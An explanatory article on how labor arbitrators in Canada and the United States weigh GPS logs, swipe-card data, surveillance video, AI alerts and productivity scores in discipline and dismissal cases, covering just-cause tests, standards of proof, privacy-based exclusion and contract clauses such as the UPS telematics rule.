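# How arbitrators weigh machine-generated evidence in discipline and dismissal cases

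## How arbitrators decide discipline and dismissal cases

In labor arbitration, a neutral arbitrator rather than a judge decides disputes between a union and an employer over their collective agreement, the contract that sets pay and working conditions. Nearly all these agreements provide for arbitration. Many of the disputes concern discipline, and in those cases the employer has to show just cause, meaning that the worker did what the employer alleges and that the penalty fits.

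For most of the history of arbitration, proof came from supervisors, co-workers and paper records. Employers in Canada and the United States now also bring machine-generated evidence, such as GPS trails, computer logs, camera clips, AI alerts and productivity scores. The term covers any record, measurement, alert or score that a device or software produces and a party offers as proof of what a person did. Arbitrators have no special test of just cause for such evidence. They apply a procedure and a set of questions that earlier arbitrators developed in the 1960s and 1970s for cases about theft, fights, absences and, in one instance, missing tags on coils of wire.

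### From discipline to a binding award

A case starts when the employer issues a warning, suspension or dismissal and the union files a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the agreement. Deadlines can be short. The agreement in *Enterprise Wire Co*, decided by arbitrator Carroll Daugherty (1966), allowed three working days. Union representatives and successively higher managers then try to settle the matter. If they fail, the union decides whether to go to arbitration. The grievor, the worker whose discipline is in dispute, usually cannot force the case to arbitration alone.

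The two sides choose the arbitrator together, often from a list that an outside agency supplies. In the United States these lists come mainly from the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS), a government agency, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit. In Canada's federally regulated industries, the Minister of Labour may appoint an arbitrator when the two sides cannot agree.

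The hearing resembles a small trial, with opening statements, witnesses, cross-examination and documents. In a discipline case the employer has the burden of proof, so it normally presents its evidence first, and it loses if the arbitrator finds the evidence evenly balanced. This matters for machine evidence because a gap in a log, or a software setting that nobody at the hearing can explain, is initially a problem for the employer.

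Courtroom rules of evidence do not bind arbitrators. Ontario's labor statute, for example, lets an arbitrator accept evidence that a court would exclude, and the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) are similarly flexible. The profession still debates how flexible arbitrators should be in practice. The National Academy of Arbitrators (2026), the main North American body of labor arbitrators, scheduled a session at its May meeting on whether to take the flexible approach of the AAA's Rule 28 or to follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern US federal courts. The National Academy of Arbitrators' *Committee on the State of the Profession 2024 Report* (2024) includes a request from advocates that arbitrators who admit doubtful evidence "for what it's worth" then state what it is worth. The request reflects the difference between admissibility (whether the arbitrator will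 consider a piece of evidence at all) and weight (how much it counts once admitted). Because arbitrators can admit evidence so freely, most arguments over machine records are about weight, although privacy limits sometimes keep a record out.

The arbitrator then writes a decision, called the award, which binds both sides. The arbitrator can uphold the discipline, cancel it, or replace it with a milder penalty, such as reinstatement without back pay.

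Courts rarely overturn arbitration awards. In the United States, the governing cases are three 1960 Supreme Court decisions known as the Steelworkers Trilogy. One of them, *Enterprise Wheel* (a different case from *Enterprise Wire*), confines arbitrators to interpreting and applying the agreement and forbids them to dispense their "own brand of industrial justice". Judges do not overturn awards that stay within those limits. Canadian courts ask whether the award was reasonable, and they have examined the written reasons more closely since the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 *Vavilov* decision. The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal found an award on pandemic sick pay unreasonable because the arbitrator neither interpreted the agreement in light of its purpose nor explained why not.

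An arbitrator's findings of fact are much harder to overturn on review. In *William Scott & Co. v. C.F.A.W., Local P-162* (1976), known to Canadian lawyers as *Wm. Scott*, the British Columbia Labour Relations Board refused to revisit what had happened at the plant, noting that it had not heard the evidence or seen the witnesses and had no transcript. If an arbitrator misreads a GPS log, the error will therefore usually stand, so the hearing is in practice the one good chance to test machine-generated evidence.

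### The three questions of *Wm. Scott*

*Wm. Scott* is better known for its treatment of cause. The board began with the older law of master and servant, under which an employer could end a contract with reasonable notice and no reason, or without notice for serious misconduct. The employer could not suspend anyone, so dismissal was the only discipline available. Collective agreements gave workers past probation something like tenure and gave employers a graduated set of lesser penalties, which made it natural to expect employers to try those first.

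By the 1960s, Canadian arbitrators had concluded that they could replace a dismissal with a lesser penalty, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled otherwise in *Port Arthur Shipbuilding* (1968). Three employees had left their jobs to work for someone else, and an arbitration board had replaced their dismissal with suspension. The court held that once the board found facts justifying discipline, the choice of penalty belonged to management. Legislatures across the country reversed this by statute. British Columbia's version let arbitrators decide that a dismissal was "excessive in all the circumstances of the case" and substitute another measure.

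In *Wm. Scott*, the board fully interpreted that power for the first time. The employer had dismissed Mrs. Martelli over a statement about inefficiencies at its plant. The board wrote that arbitrators in dismissal cases should ask three separate questions. Has the employee given just and reasonable cause for some form of discipline? If so, was dismissal an excessive response in all the circumstances? If it was excessive, what should replace it?

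The first question is mostly about facts, and it is where a machine record usually enters. The second calls for what the board described as an especially searching look at management's decision. It listed five things to weigh:

- how serious the offence was;
- whether the worker planned or repeated it, or acted in a passing moment, perhaps under provocation;
- whether the worker had long service and a fairly clean record;
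- whether the employer had already tried milder discipline;
- whether the dismissal matched the employer's treatment of other people.

The board also quoted an older list from the 1964 *Steel Equipment* award, which included other factors such as the employer's failure to let the grievor explain or deny the alleged offence.

Under this approach, no offence leads automatically to dismissal. The board cited awards that had taken that view even of theft, assault on a supervisor and the falsification of payment records. Falsifying payment records closely resembles what employers now call time theft, claiming pay for time not worked, the charge that location and login data most often support. The third question prevents a worker with a partly good case from getting off "scot-free" because the employer overreacted. An arbitrator may impose a penalty that the employer could not have imposed itself,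 as one board did when it removed a worker's accumulated seniority. Arbitrators across Canada still organize dismissal awards around these questions, and stewards (workplace representatives) at the British Columbia Nurses' Union learn them from a reference sheet, *W.M. Scott Principles* (2019).

### Daugherty's seven tests

US agreements seldom define just cause. Raphael, in *Arbitrating "Just Cause" for Employee Discipline and Discharge* (2021), quotes the arbitrators' own shorthand for the difficulty, "we know it when we see it," alongside vaguer formulas about reasonable and arbitrary discipline. Daugherty faced an agreement with no definition in *Enterprise Wire*, so he supplied one as an appendix to his award. It takes the form of seven questions about what the company did before it imposed the discipline:

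1. Did it warn the worker of the likely consequences of the conduct?
2. Did its rule or order relate reasonably to running the business, and to the performance it could properly expect of the worker?
3. Did it try, before acting, to find out whether the worker had broken the rule?
4. Did it investigate fairly and objectively?
5. Did it obtain substantial evidence of guilt?
6. Had it applied its rules and penalties evenly to everyone?
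7. Did the penalty fit the seriousness of the proven offence and the worker's record?

A single "no" normally means that the employer lacked just cause, though Daugherty allowed a weak "no" to reduce the penalty without cancelling it. Under his notes on the investigation, the manager who decides the case may act as prosecutor and judge but not as a witness, and must "actively search out witnesses and evidence" instead of accepting whatever comes in. Daugherty's list gives much more attention to the employer's process than *Wm. Scott* does, which focuses on the worker's conduct and the justice of the outcome.

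The case shows how Daugherty applied the tests to thin evidence. The company hired the grievor, called X in the award, in April 1965 to clean wire rod in acid and tag each set of coils afterwards. It dismissed him that October for absences and for leaving coils untagged or half-tagged. X said he had tagged them all. His foreman had spot-checked the tags on those evenings and found them satisfactory, but the checks ended an hour before the shift did, and nobody looked again until morning. Daugherty noted that the record was "blank" from 10 p.m. onwards. The company conceded that somebody else might have removed the tags overnight. Daugherty thought its case would have been stronger if it had questioned the material handlers, and he scored the investigation a "moderate" yes.

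He also wrote that he had no way to resolve the conflict in the testimony. He asked instead whether the plant manager had reasonable grounds for believing his subordinates, and he upheld the dismissal because he found that the manager did.

Today a camera or a scanner log would probably cover those missing hours, which is a large part of why employers want such systems. Daugherty closed the gap by asking only whether the manager reasonably believed the evidence. Under that test, a manager who reasonably trusts a faulty device passes, and a worker can lose a job over something that never happened. An arbitrator who decides the facts independently, as Canadian arbitrators do, has to ask whether the device was right. To my knowledge, most US arbitrators now also make their own findings.

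US arbitrators don't have to use the seven tests. Many do, but many others just ask whether the employer proved the misconduct and chose a fair penalty. Daugherty also wanted arbitrators to defer to employers. He compared the arbitrator to an appeal court and called leniency the employer's prerogative. According to the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Working at the margins of just cause*, arbitrators used to uphold a discharge unless it was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, but have since moved to judging for themselves whether it was reasonable.

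### How much proof the employer needs

The usual standard in both countries is the balance of probabilities, which US awards call the preponderance of the evidence. The arbitrator must find it more likely than not that the worker committed the alleged misconduct, a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required in criminal courts.

Arbitrators have long been uneasy about applying such a modest standard to accusations like theft or fraud, which can hurt a person's chances of getting another job. The Supreme Court of Canada addressed this concern in *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), a civil suit by a former residential-school student who alleged that a supervisor had sexually assaulted him. Lower courts had sometimes required stronger proof for more serious allegations. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that civil cases have one standard, the balance of probabilities,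 whatever the allegation. It added that the evidence must always be "clear, convincing and cogent" enough to meet that standard. Canadian arbitrators often quote this phrase in dismissal cases. It describes the quality of the evidence and does not set a higher standard.

US arbitrators have no equivalent ruling and remain divided. Some apply the preponderance standard to every charge. Others require the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence when the charge is dishonesty or a crime, and a few have asked for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The argument for a higher standard is that a dismissal for stealing carries a stigma and makes it hard to find work. The argument against it is that the agreement usually contains only the phrase "just cause", without setting out two standards, and that a higher standard forces some employers to take back people who probably did steal.

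With machine records, the choice of standard of proof tends to matter most when the question is intent. A log may show beyond serious dispute that a van stood in a driveway for an hour. The arbitrator must infer separately whether the driver was cheating, finishing paperwork or waiting for a dispatcher, and the log may contain no evidence about the reason.

### Four kinds of machine output

"The GPS data" or "the system" can refer to several things, which go wrong in different ways. In an invented example, a telematics (vehicle-tracking) unit in a delivery van logs the van's position every thirty seconds, producing a raw record. Software calculates from that record that the van stood still for 47 minutes outside the scheduled break, which is a computed measure. A rule or a trained model then labels the stop "unauthorized personal use," which is a classification. Finally, the system produces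 a recommended penalty of a three-day suspension, because this is the driver's second such label in a month.

A raw record can be wrong because of a device error, such as a drifting clock, a signal that bounced off a building or a gap in the log. An accurate record can also be attributed to the wrong person, for example when two workers share a login. The remedy is usually independent corroboration, such as a witness, a second device or an admission.

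The computed measure has all of those faults and also depends on choices somebody made about the formula, such as how long a van must stand still before the time counts as idle, or whether a gap in the signal counts as stopped. Different choices can turn the same log into 47 minutes of idle time or 30. A productivity score, which compares a worker's output with a standard time or target, is also a computed measure, and a low score may reflect inability rather than misconduct.

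When violations are rare, most of a classifier's alerts can be wrong even if its overall accuracy is high. If drivers hold a phone in one of every 200 video clips, 10,000 clips will include 50 real cases. Software that catches 90 percent of those cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other clips will flag 45 real cases and about 100 innocent clips. Any one alert is then right about 31 percent of the time, well short of more likely than not, although the vendor could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy. Arbitrators do not do this calculation, and in most cases they do not need to, because somebody can watch the clip. The calculation matters when the clip is gone or nobody watched it. Even an accurate label may not settle the case, since whether conduct was "unauthorized" depends on what supervisors allowed.

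A recommended penalty is a judgment about what should happen to a person, and it falls under the second *Wm. Scott* question and Daugherty's seventh. Software that counts labels cannot account for provocation, twenty years of good service or a supervisor who tolerated the practice unless someone enters that information. An arbitrator can accept every fact in the file and still find the suspension excessive.

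### Which cases become public

Published awards are a small and unrepresentative sample of these disputes. Most grievances never reach an arbitrator, and most of those that do end without a decision. The National Academy of Arbitrators found that fewer than 30 percent of the arbitration panels set up by US agencies lead to a decision. In fiscal 2023 the FMCS received 9,705 requests for panels, and the Academy's tables list either 717 or 954 awards, so at most about one request in ten produced an award. The Academy's committee counted Canadian awards in a commercial legal database. Between 2010 and 2023, they fell from 702 to 305 in Ontario and from 202 to 141 in British Columbia. The committee had too little information to count awards in Quebec.

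The cases that settle are not a random sample. An employer with a clear video and an admission will often get a resignation, and an employer whose tracking data is discredited in the first meeting will often withdraw the discipline. Arbitrators are left with the contested cases in between, so the share of published awards that employers win does not show how often machine-generated evidence is accurate.

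Even a finished award may stay private. US arbitrators' professional code bars them from publishing an award without the parties' consent. Some Canadian jurisdictions, including British Columbia, require arbitrators to file awards with the government, but filed awards can still be hard to get. For example, the Courthouse Libraries BC catalogue entry for the Martelli award, *Wm. Scott & Co. & Canadian Food & Allied Workers Local P 162*, directs readers to microfiche for the full text.

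An award does not bind the next arbitrator the way a higher court's ruling binds a lower court. Arbitrators read one another's awards and cite those that persuade them, and under *Vavilov* a Canadian arbitrator who departs from settled practice should explain why. Two arbitrators can still reach opposite results on similar tracking data, with no appeal court to reconcile them. A single award is therefore evidence of how one experienced arbitrator reasoned about one set of facts.

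The largest omission is workers without a union. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) puts union representation at 11.2 percent of U.S. wage and salary workers, or 16.5 million people, in 2025, though the Bureau had no October data because of the federal government shutdown. Membership, a slightly narrower measure, was 32.9 percent in the public sector and 5.9 percent in the private sector. Coverage is much higher in Canada, where Statistics Canada's *Quality of Employment in Canada* put it at 30.4 percent of employees in 2023, with 76.7 percent in the public sector and 15.5 percent in the private. The agency's 2025 figure was 30.6 percent, as reported in the Alberta Worker's *Alberta had worst unionization rate in 2025* (2026).

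US union membership is 13.6 percent in transportation and warehousing but only 1.3 percent in professional and technical services and 0.8 percent in finance. Awards about drivers and vehicles are therefore likely to be more common than awards about monitored office staff, and the office cases will come disproportionately from government employers. Most private-sector employees in either country who lose a job over a machine-generated log or score can't invoke a just-cause clause or take their case to an arbitrator.

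## When machine records are admitted or excluded

A dispute over admissibility usually starts with a union motion to exclude the employer's recording or data log. The union argues that the employer had no right to collect the record, or no right to use it for discipline. The motion can decide the whole case, because the record is often the only proof of what the worker did.

Arbitrators tend to ask first whether anything limited the employer's use of the device, such as a clause in the collective agreement, a promise to the staff or a privacy statute. If so, they ask whether the employer broke that limit, and then whether the breach justifies excluding evidence that may well be true. If there was no such limit, they have to decide whether the worker's privacy interest alone is enough to exclude the record. Canadian arbitrators have disagreed about that for decades.

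Arbitrators sometimes need to hear other evidence before they can decide whether to admit a machine record. A Toronto grocery store dismissed a worker for gross misconduct, insubordination, breach of trust and breaking its alcohol policy, relying partly on surveillance of his breaks. The union moved to exclude the video, the photographs and any testimony about what the watchers saw. In February 2021, in *Valu-Mart Toronto 2729 (Bayview) and Unifor Local 414*, arbitrator Levinson ruled the motion premature because neither side had yet called evidence about why the store began watching. An employer may therefore have to have a manager testify about how the surveillance started before the arbitrator sees the video or photographs.

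### Relevance and reasonableness

The two sides at Valu-Mart also disagreed about which test to apply. The store asked for the relevance approach, under which an arbitrator admits any record that bears on the issue, however the employer obtained it. Arbitrators who take this approach reason that the hearing is meant to find out what happened, and that labor statutes free them from courtroom rules so that they can hear more. If the surveillance was improper, the union can file a separate grievance about it.

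The union asked for the reasonableness approach, under which the employer must justify the surveillance before the arbitrator will consider the result. Canadian HR Reporter describes a Canadian National Railway case in which the arbitrator required the employer to show that it had reasonable grounds for secretly watching a person in his private life and that it did so reasonably. Many arbitrators also ask whether the employer could have found out by less intrusive means.

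According to Emond Harnden's *Employee video surveillance and the new federal privacy legislation*, the arbitrator in a 2004 case at Securicor, an armoured-car company, identified three lines of authority on whether to admit surveillance video of an employee. The employee was suspected of stealing cash, and an investigator who feared he was about to flee drove to his house and filmed him on the street outside.

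The choice of test rarely matters when the employer had good grounds and acted sensibly. It matters most when an employer acts on a hunch that turns out to be right, as happened at Crown Packaging in British Columbia.

An employee with 34 and a half years' service asked for vacation from October 7 to 11, 2013, the week before Thanksgiving. The company approved only the first two days. On the Friday before that week, he reported back pain to first aid. On October 8 he asked again for the rest of the week, and the company again refused. The next morning he called in sick, saying he had a back problem and a doctor's note. The company had heard that he was planning a road trip, and it hired a private investigator that day. It later dismissed him for fraudulently claiming sick leave, based on the investigator's video.

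Arbitrator James Dorsey excluded the video. British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act lets an employer collect information about an employee without consent if that is reasonable for managing or ending the employment. Dorsey held that suspicion alone did not meet this standard when nothing in the man's history made it more believable. The man had taken eight sick days in three years. According to a case note on Mondaq, a legal news site, Dorsey thought the company should have tried milder steps, such as requiring the man to deliver his doctor's note in person or asking for his consent to confirm the visit to the doctor. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Case Note* (2015) points out that the company's suspicions were correct.

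Under the relevance approach, the arbitrator would have admitted the video and the man would have had to answer it. Dorsey instead judged the company on what it knew on October 9, before the investigator had filmed anything. One objection is that this let a worker who abused sick leave escape the consequences. But if evidence of misconduct could justify the filming afterwards, employers would have reason to film workers before they had good grounds. Innocent workers whom they filmed would rarely learn of it, since employers don't bring videos that show no misconduct to arbitration.

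In New Brunswick, a hidden camera caught seven paper-mill employees entering co-workers' numbers to get batteries, welding gloves and other supplies from a dispensing machine. The arbitrator refused to use the film and cancelled their suspensions. OHS Insider's *OK to Use Secret Video Surveillance Film to Discipline Employees* reports that a court overturned his decision in 2018 and ordered a new hearing with the film admitted as evidence, because neither the law nor the collective agreement forbade the camera.

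A Nova Scotia arbitrator reached a similar result in 2023 by considering reasonableness. A van for transporting inmates recorded audio whenever its engine was running, and two corrections officers did not know it. After a hospital employee complained about their conduct, the employer interviewed the officers and the inmate before downloading the recording. According to Fasken's *Audio Recordings from Work Vehicle Are Admissible as Evidence in Termination Grievance*, the arbitrator admitted the recording because the employer already had other evidence of misconduct when it listened, and because the officers could hardly expect privacy when the inmate could hear every word.

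Privacy statutes explain part of this divergence. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have privacy laws covering private-sector employees. A federal law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), covers employees of federally regulated businesses such as railways and banks. Most private-sector workers in Ontario and New Brunswick have no equivalent protection, so an arbitrator there who wants to exclude a record must rely on the agreement or general principles.

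Under the federal law, the employer's purpose matters greatly. In *Eastmond* (2004), the Federal Court accepted cameras that Canadian Pacific had installed to deter theft and vandalism. According to Williams's *Application to Enforce Privacy Commissioner's Finding on Video Surveillance Dismissed*, the court also excused the railway from getting consent, because asking thieves and vandals for permission to film them could defeat the cameras' purpose. Ten years later, arbitrator Christine Schmidt ruled against Canadian National, which had pointed a camera at a bulletin board after somebody posted offensive material there. Security World's *Federal Labour Arbitrator Rules That the Installation of a Video Camera Without* reports her finding that the railway was not investigating a breach of an agreement or the law, so it could not film without consent.

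### The swipe cards at Zellstoff Celgar

Employees know about a system that logs everyone all day, unlike a hidden camera, so the argument is about what the employer said the system was for.

The Zellstoff Celgar pulp mill in British Columbia introduced swipe cards in 2015. Workers needed them to enter and leave the site and to reach certain safety-sensitive areas, and a computer recorded when and where each person came and went. Management intended from the start to use the data for attendance, but it told workers, in meetings and in writing, that the cards were for safety, particularly to account for everyone in an evacuation. In December 2016 it dismissed a lead-hand welder for time theft. He had reported eight-hour days, but the card data showed him arriving late and leaving early.

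Arbitrator Robert Blasina excluded the card data, which was the mill's key evidence of time theft. British Columbia's Act did not require the mill to get the workers' consent, but it did require "meaningful" notice of the purpose. A reference to "accountability" was too vague to tell workers that the cards could lead to discipline. Blasina was critical because proper notice would have been so easy to give, according to Roper Greyell's *The Need To Notify* (2018).

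The employer tried again with more swipe-card data and the welder's admissions when managers confronted him about the discrepancies. According to a commentary on Mondaq, arbitrator Blasina excluded the data but allowed the admissions. He wrote that a breach of the statute may be a strong reason to exclude evidence, but that British Columbia has no "automatic exclusionary rule" and arbitrators keep their discretion. In a third case at the mill, with a different grievor and very similar facts, arbitrator Sims also excluded the data and described the usual approach as balancing the interests on each side.

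The ruling on admissions lets an employer get around its own breach, because managers can read an improperly collected log, question the worker about it and bring only the answers to the hearing. An admission is often better evidence than a log, since the worker knows why he left early and the card reader does not record the reason. But workers sometimes accept a record because they cannot remember the events well enough to dispute it, and if the log is excluded, nobody at the hearing can check the admission against it.

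### Quebec's two-part rule

British Columbia arbitrators have discretion over whether to admit improperly obtained evidence. In Quebec, Article 2858 of the Civil Code requires a court, even if nobody objects, to reject evidence obtained in a way that violated fundamental rights and freedoms if its use would tend to bring the administration of justice into disrepute. Quebec arbitrators apply the same test. These rights come mainly from the province's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which protects private life and entitles workers to fair and reasonable conditions of employment.

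Arguments over workplace surveillance usually begin with whether the employer violated the worker's privacy. In a 1999 case about a worker at the Bridgestone/Firestone tire plant in Joliette, whose employer had filmed him away from work, the Quebec Court of Appeal treated such surveillance as an apparent breach of privacy that the employer could justify by showing rational grounds and reasonable means. An employer that meets this test has committed no violation, so the arbitrator does not reach the question of disrepute. If there was a violation, the arbitrator must weigh its seriousness against the interest in learning the truth, so a revealing record may be admitted despite a minor breach.

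Fasken's *Probative Video Evidence* (2025) describes a case in which an employer dismissed a man for time theft in November 2018. The employer relied on video and on reports of how the receptionist's computer had been used. The arbitrator first considered whether there had been an infringement, found none, and admitted both the video and the reports over the union's objection.

### Limits the parties write themselves

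Where no privacy statute applies, the wording of the collective agreement can settle whether machine records are admitted, as it did in *Autoliv Canada Inc. and Unifor Local 1941*, an Ontario award of May 13, 2026. Crljenica (2026) had to interpret Letter #42 of the agreement, in which the company and the union agreed in principle that security cameras would not be used "to monitor employee productivity or performance," and that camera evidence would not support discipline on those grounds. The company kept the right to review and use recordings "in regard to safety events, theft, property damage, and misconduct."

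The grievor drove a lift truck. A barrel's contents spilled onto the floor during a barrel change, and another time his truck hit a traffic mirror. The union said he reported both incidents himself. Managers reviewed the day's video because of these incidents and, according to the company, discovered that he had taken breaks far longer than the rules allowed. The company dismissed him for the breaks, and the video was its only evidence.

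The union argued that Letter #42 let the company discipline an employee based on video only if a specific event had prompted the review, and that the review had to be limited to that event unless the company had reasonable grounds to go further. It said managers could watch the footage of the spill and the collision, but could not search the rest for misconduct. Alternatively, it argued that the long breaks were a productivity or performance issue. The company called the breaks time theft. It replied that the letter contained no such conditions, and that the union's reading would stop it from acting on misconduct it happened to see while investigating something else.

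Crljenica admitted the video without hearing evidence. Levinson had refused to do so without evidence, but Crljenica thought the motion depended only on the wording of the letter. The letter's one restriction was on discipline for productivity or performance. He found nothing in it that required an event to trigger a review, limited the review to the circumstances of that event, or required the company to justify looking at the video. The company also cited four earlier cases in which it had disciplined workers based on video and no grievance followed. The union replied that specific events had triggered all four, but Crljenica did not need to rely on these cases.

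The arbitrator had not seen the video, so he could not rule on whether long breaks were a productivity issue, but he thought they probably were not if the evidence supported the company's account. The distinction matters because the letter protects a worker who is slow but not one who is cheating, and the same footage of an empty lift truck could support either description. The award leaves the company to prove which it was. The ruling also gives workers at the plant a reason to hesitate before reporting a minor accident, since the report can lead managers to review the rest of the shift.

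The union's best precedents involved stricter wording. In a 1987 case between the City of Niagara Falls and its transit union, the agreement allowed cameras "for security purposes only." Arbitrator Bendel excluded the video because the discipline had nothing to do with security. In two Canadian Pacific cases from 2015, the railway had told employees that it did not actively monitor them through its yard cameras and that it reviewed recordings only to investigate claims of theft or break-in. The arbitrator excluded the video because using it broke that undertaking. Crljenica's award attributes these decisions to Albertyn in its list of the union's authorities but to M. Picher in its reasoning, so it is safer to look them up by case number, 4362 and 4363 at the Canadian Railway Office of Arbitration.

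Crljenica concluded from these cases that arbitrators exclude evidence obtained in violation of the collective agreement. This principle is narrower than the railway cases, where the employer broke a promise it had made on its own, but broader than a 2015 award involving the Ottawa-Carleton school board, where the parties had written the board's video surveillance procedure into their agreement. The board hired a security company to film custodians who were allegedly smoking marijuana beside a school during a break, and then dismissed one of them. According to Mondaq's *Covert Video Surveillance Overturns Wrongful Dismissal Case*, the union argued that the approval paperwork was missing, that the security company had not delivered the video securely, and that the policy allowed cameras only for safety, protecting property and identifying intruders.

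Arbitrator Paula Knopf found breaches of the procedure but admitted the video. As Canadian Labour Reporter (2015) quotes her, "The existence of video recordings is not the 'prejudice' caused by the omissions." The union had to show that the missed steps themselves had harmed the custodian, and it did not. A union that wants a breach to lead to exclusion would do better to write that into the clause.

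### Why US arbitrators usually admit the record

American arbitrators hear the same objections but exclude much less evidence. No general US privacy statute protects private-sector workers as British Columbia's Act does, though some states require notice of electronic monitoring. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by government employers but not private ones. Arbitration rules also let the arbitrator decide what is relevant, and many arbitrators would rather admit a doubtful record and give it less weight than have the losing side complain that they refused to hear evidence.

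The law on overturning awards also gives arbitrators a slight reason to admit evidence. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, which courts consult in labor cases, a court may set aside an award if the arbitrator refused to hear pertinent and material evidence. That risk is small, but an arbitrator who admits too much evidence runs almost none. In *Misco* (1987), an arbitrator had disregarded evidence of marijuana in a worker's car because the company learned of it only after the dismissal, and the Supreme Court let the award stand.

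In a Water Department dismissal award published by the City of Philadelphia (2025), both lawyers had "a complete opportunity to introduce relevant and admissible documentary evidence." In a hearing like this, the union focuses on how much weight the records deserve, asking who can explain the log, whether anyone checked the clock, and whether a supervisor had allowed the conduct.

Unions can also go to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the Board held that an employer must bargain with the union before installing hidden cameras. It compared the cameras to drug tests and polygraphs, which employers also use to find out whether workers have done something wrong and which can lead to dismissal. The employer need not reveal each camera's location, since the two sides can bargain over when it will use cameras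 and what it will do with the footage.

An employer's failure to bargain over surveillance seldom saves a worker's job. At an Anheuser-Busch brewery, the company installed hidden cameras without bargaining and disciplined workers for what the cameras recorded. The National Labor Relations Board found the installation unlawful, but in 2007 it declined to order reinstatement or back pay because the National Labor Relations Act forbids both when an employer has dismissed someone for cause. The usual remedy is an order to bargain. An arbitrator can still consider the footage, because an arbitrator's authority comes from the collective agreement, not from the Board.

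The duty to bargain is more useful before a system is installed, when the main question is whether the union has already given up its right to bargain. The National Labor Relations Board reconsidered that question in *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (McFerran, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), a dispute over truck cameras. The agreement had a management rights clause, which reserves general powers to the employer. Under the Board's 2019 *MV Transportation* decision, such a clause could be enough to let the employer act without bargaining. The majority overruled that decision and required the waiver to be "clear and unmistakable," as Foley & Lardner's *National Labor Relations Board Makes It Difficult for Unionized Employers to Make* (2024) explains. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers, reports that Member Kaplan objected in dissent that the company apparently never put cameras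 in the union drivers' trucks, that it had bargained, and that those drivers drove only five or six of its 400 trucks. The Board changed the standard twice in five years as its political majority changed, so a union would be unwise to count on the current one.

### Records that cannot stand alone

Some agreements admit machine records but limit what the employer can do with them. The best-known example is the 2023 to 2028 contract between the parcel company UPS and the Teamsters union, which covers UPS drivers and was ratified in August 2023 (Hadero and Ott, 2023, *UPS drivers are rolling in dough as union spikes the ball*).

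Teamsters Local 89's *2023 National Master Agreement TA* (2023), the tentative agreement that members voted on, bars UPS from disciplining an employee "based solely upon information received from GPS, telematics, or any successor system" that tracks movements, unless the employee engages in dishonesty. For any other violation serious enough for discharge, the company "must confirm by direct observation or other corroborating evidence." Before issuing a warning notice based only on tracking data, UPS must have verbally counseled the employee about the same infraction. Driver-facing sensors may sound an alert in the cab and support coaching of new drivers, but UPS may not use them in any phase of discipline.

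Suppose GPS data shows a van off its route for forty minutes. UPS can present the data at a hearing, but it also needs other evidence, such as testimony from a supervisor who saw the van there. The clause does not define "other corroborating evidence," so a second company system, like the handheld device on which drivers record deliveries, might count, or an arbitrator might want a human source. The GPS and handheld records could also share an error if one takes its location or time from the other.

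Most of the argument is over the exception for dishonesty. The contract defines dishonesty as an intentional act or omission by which employees "intend to defraud the Company," and a driver's failure to remember accurately what the technology recorded is not dishonesty by itself. If a driver logs a delivery attempt at an address the van never reached, UPS can call it fraud and rely on the data alone. But an arbitrator who reads the definition strictly would want evidence of intent beyond the GPS data. If the arbitrator instead infers intent from the mismatch between the log and the GPS data, drivers have little protection left against discipline based on the data alone.

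Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a dissident group within the union, has long argued that the second reading prevails. In *Technology Harassment and "Dishonesty"* (2013), the group wrote that UPS had fired drivers for "dishonesty" over common practices that managers sometimes encouraged, such as recording an attempted delivery for a missed package, and that panels had repeatedly upheld the dismissals. Its leaflet *Technology & Discipline* asserts, without giving a count, that UPS alleges dishonesty in the vast majority of its technology-based terminations. Both pieces predate the current wording, which extends the protection to all discipline rather than discharge alone but keeps the exception the group attacked.

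Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Language Needed to Protect UPS Drivers from Spy Technology* reports that UPS fired a driver with 21 years' service after seeing activity on his handheld device during a recorded lunch. He had entered a one-hour lunch on the device, realized he would miss some business deliveries, and cut the lunch short to make them. This is an advocate's account, but it describes a real weakness in this kind of data, because the log was accurate yet consistent with both cheating and working unpaid.

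UPS defends the technology mainly on safety grounds. FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group* reports the company's position that the cameras and sensors it was testing would make drivers and the public safer. UPS also uses telematics to schedule vehicle maintenance and monitor driving, according to SHRM's *Can Monitoring Company Vehicles Drive Safety*. There is also a reasonable case for the exception, because drivers work alone and a false delivery record may have no witness. A strict corroboration rule could make such fraud almost impossible to punish.

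No award applying the current clause appears to be publicly available to show which reading arbitrators prefer. The Teamsters' *UPS Arbitration Awards and Court Decisions Database Case Topics / Issues* (2022) has headings for dishonesty, falsification of records and stealing time, but none for GPS or telematics. The hearing procedure helps explain the lack of published awards. Under the rules printed in the Teamsters' *Local 804 and United Parcel Service Supplemental Agreement*, which covers a New York local, a joint panel of union and company officials hears discipline cases, and an arbitrator breaks deadlocks. Either side may present "any evidence bearing on the facts," the arbitrator rules on the spot, and the panel records only the decision, not the arbitrator's view of corroboration.

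Similar clauses differ in their exceptions. Law Insider's *Computer Tracking Devices* reproduces clauses from agreements at UPS Freight and its successor, TForce Freight, that bar discipline based solely on GPS or other technology. They make exceptions for conduct that creates imminent danger or amounts to something like "dishonesty or recklessness resulting in a serious accident." The wording doesn't make clear whether dishonesty must also have caused an accident.

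New York City and its unions took a different approach. The City of New York's *Telematics Alert and Disciplinary Matrix* (2026) allows discipline based on an alert alone, on a scale that depends on the conduct. Driving 20 miles per hour or more over the limit, even briefly, may bring a reprimand or worse. Under a pilot program, seatbelt and idling alerts normally bring a notification or verbal warning unless they become excessive, and harsh braking brings only a notification. The matrix favors the city in two ways. A counseling memo does not count as discipline, so the employee can attach a written response but cannot challenge it. The matrix also covers only discipline triggered solely by an alert, so an agency that uses telematics to verify a complaint does not have to follow the scale.

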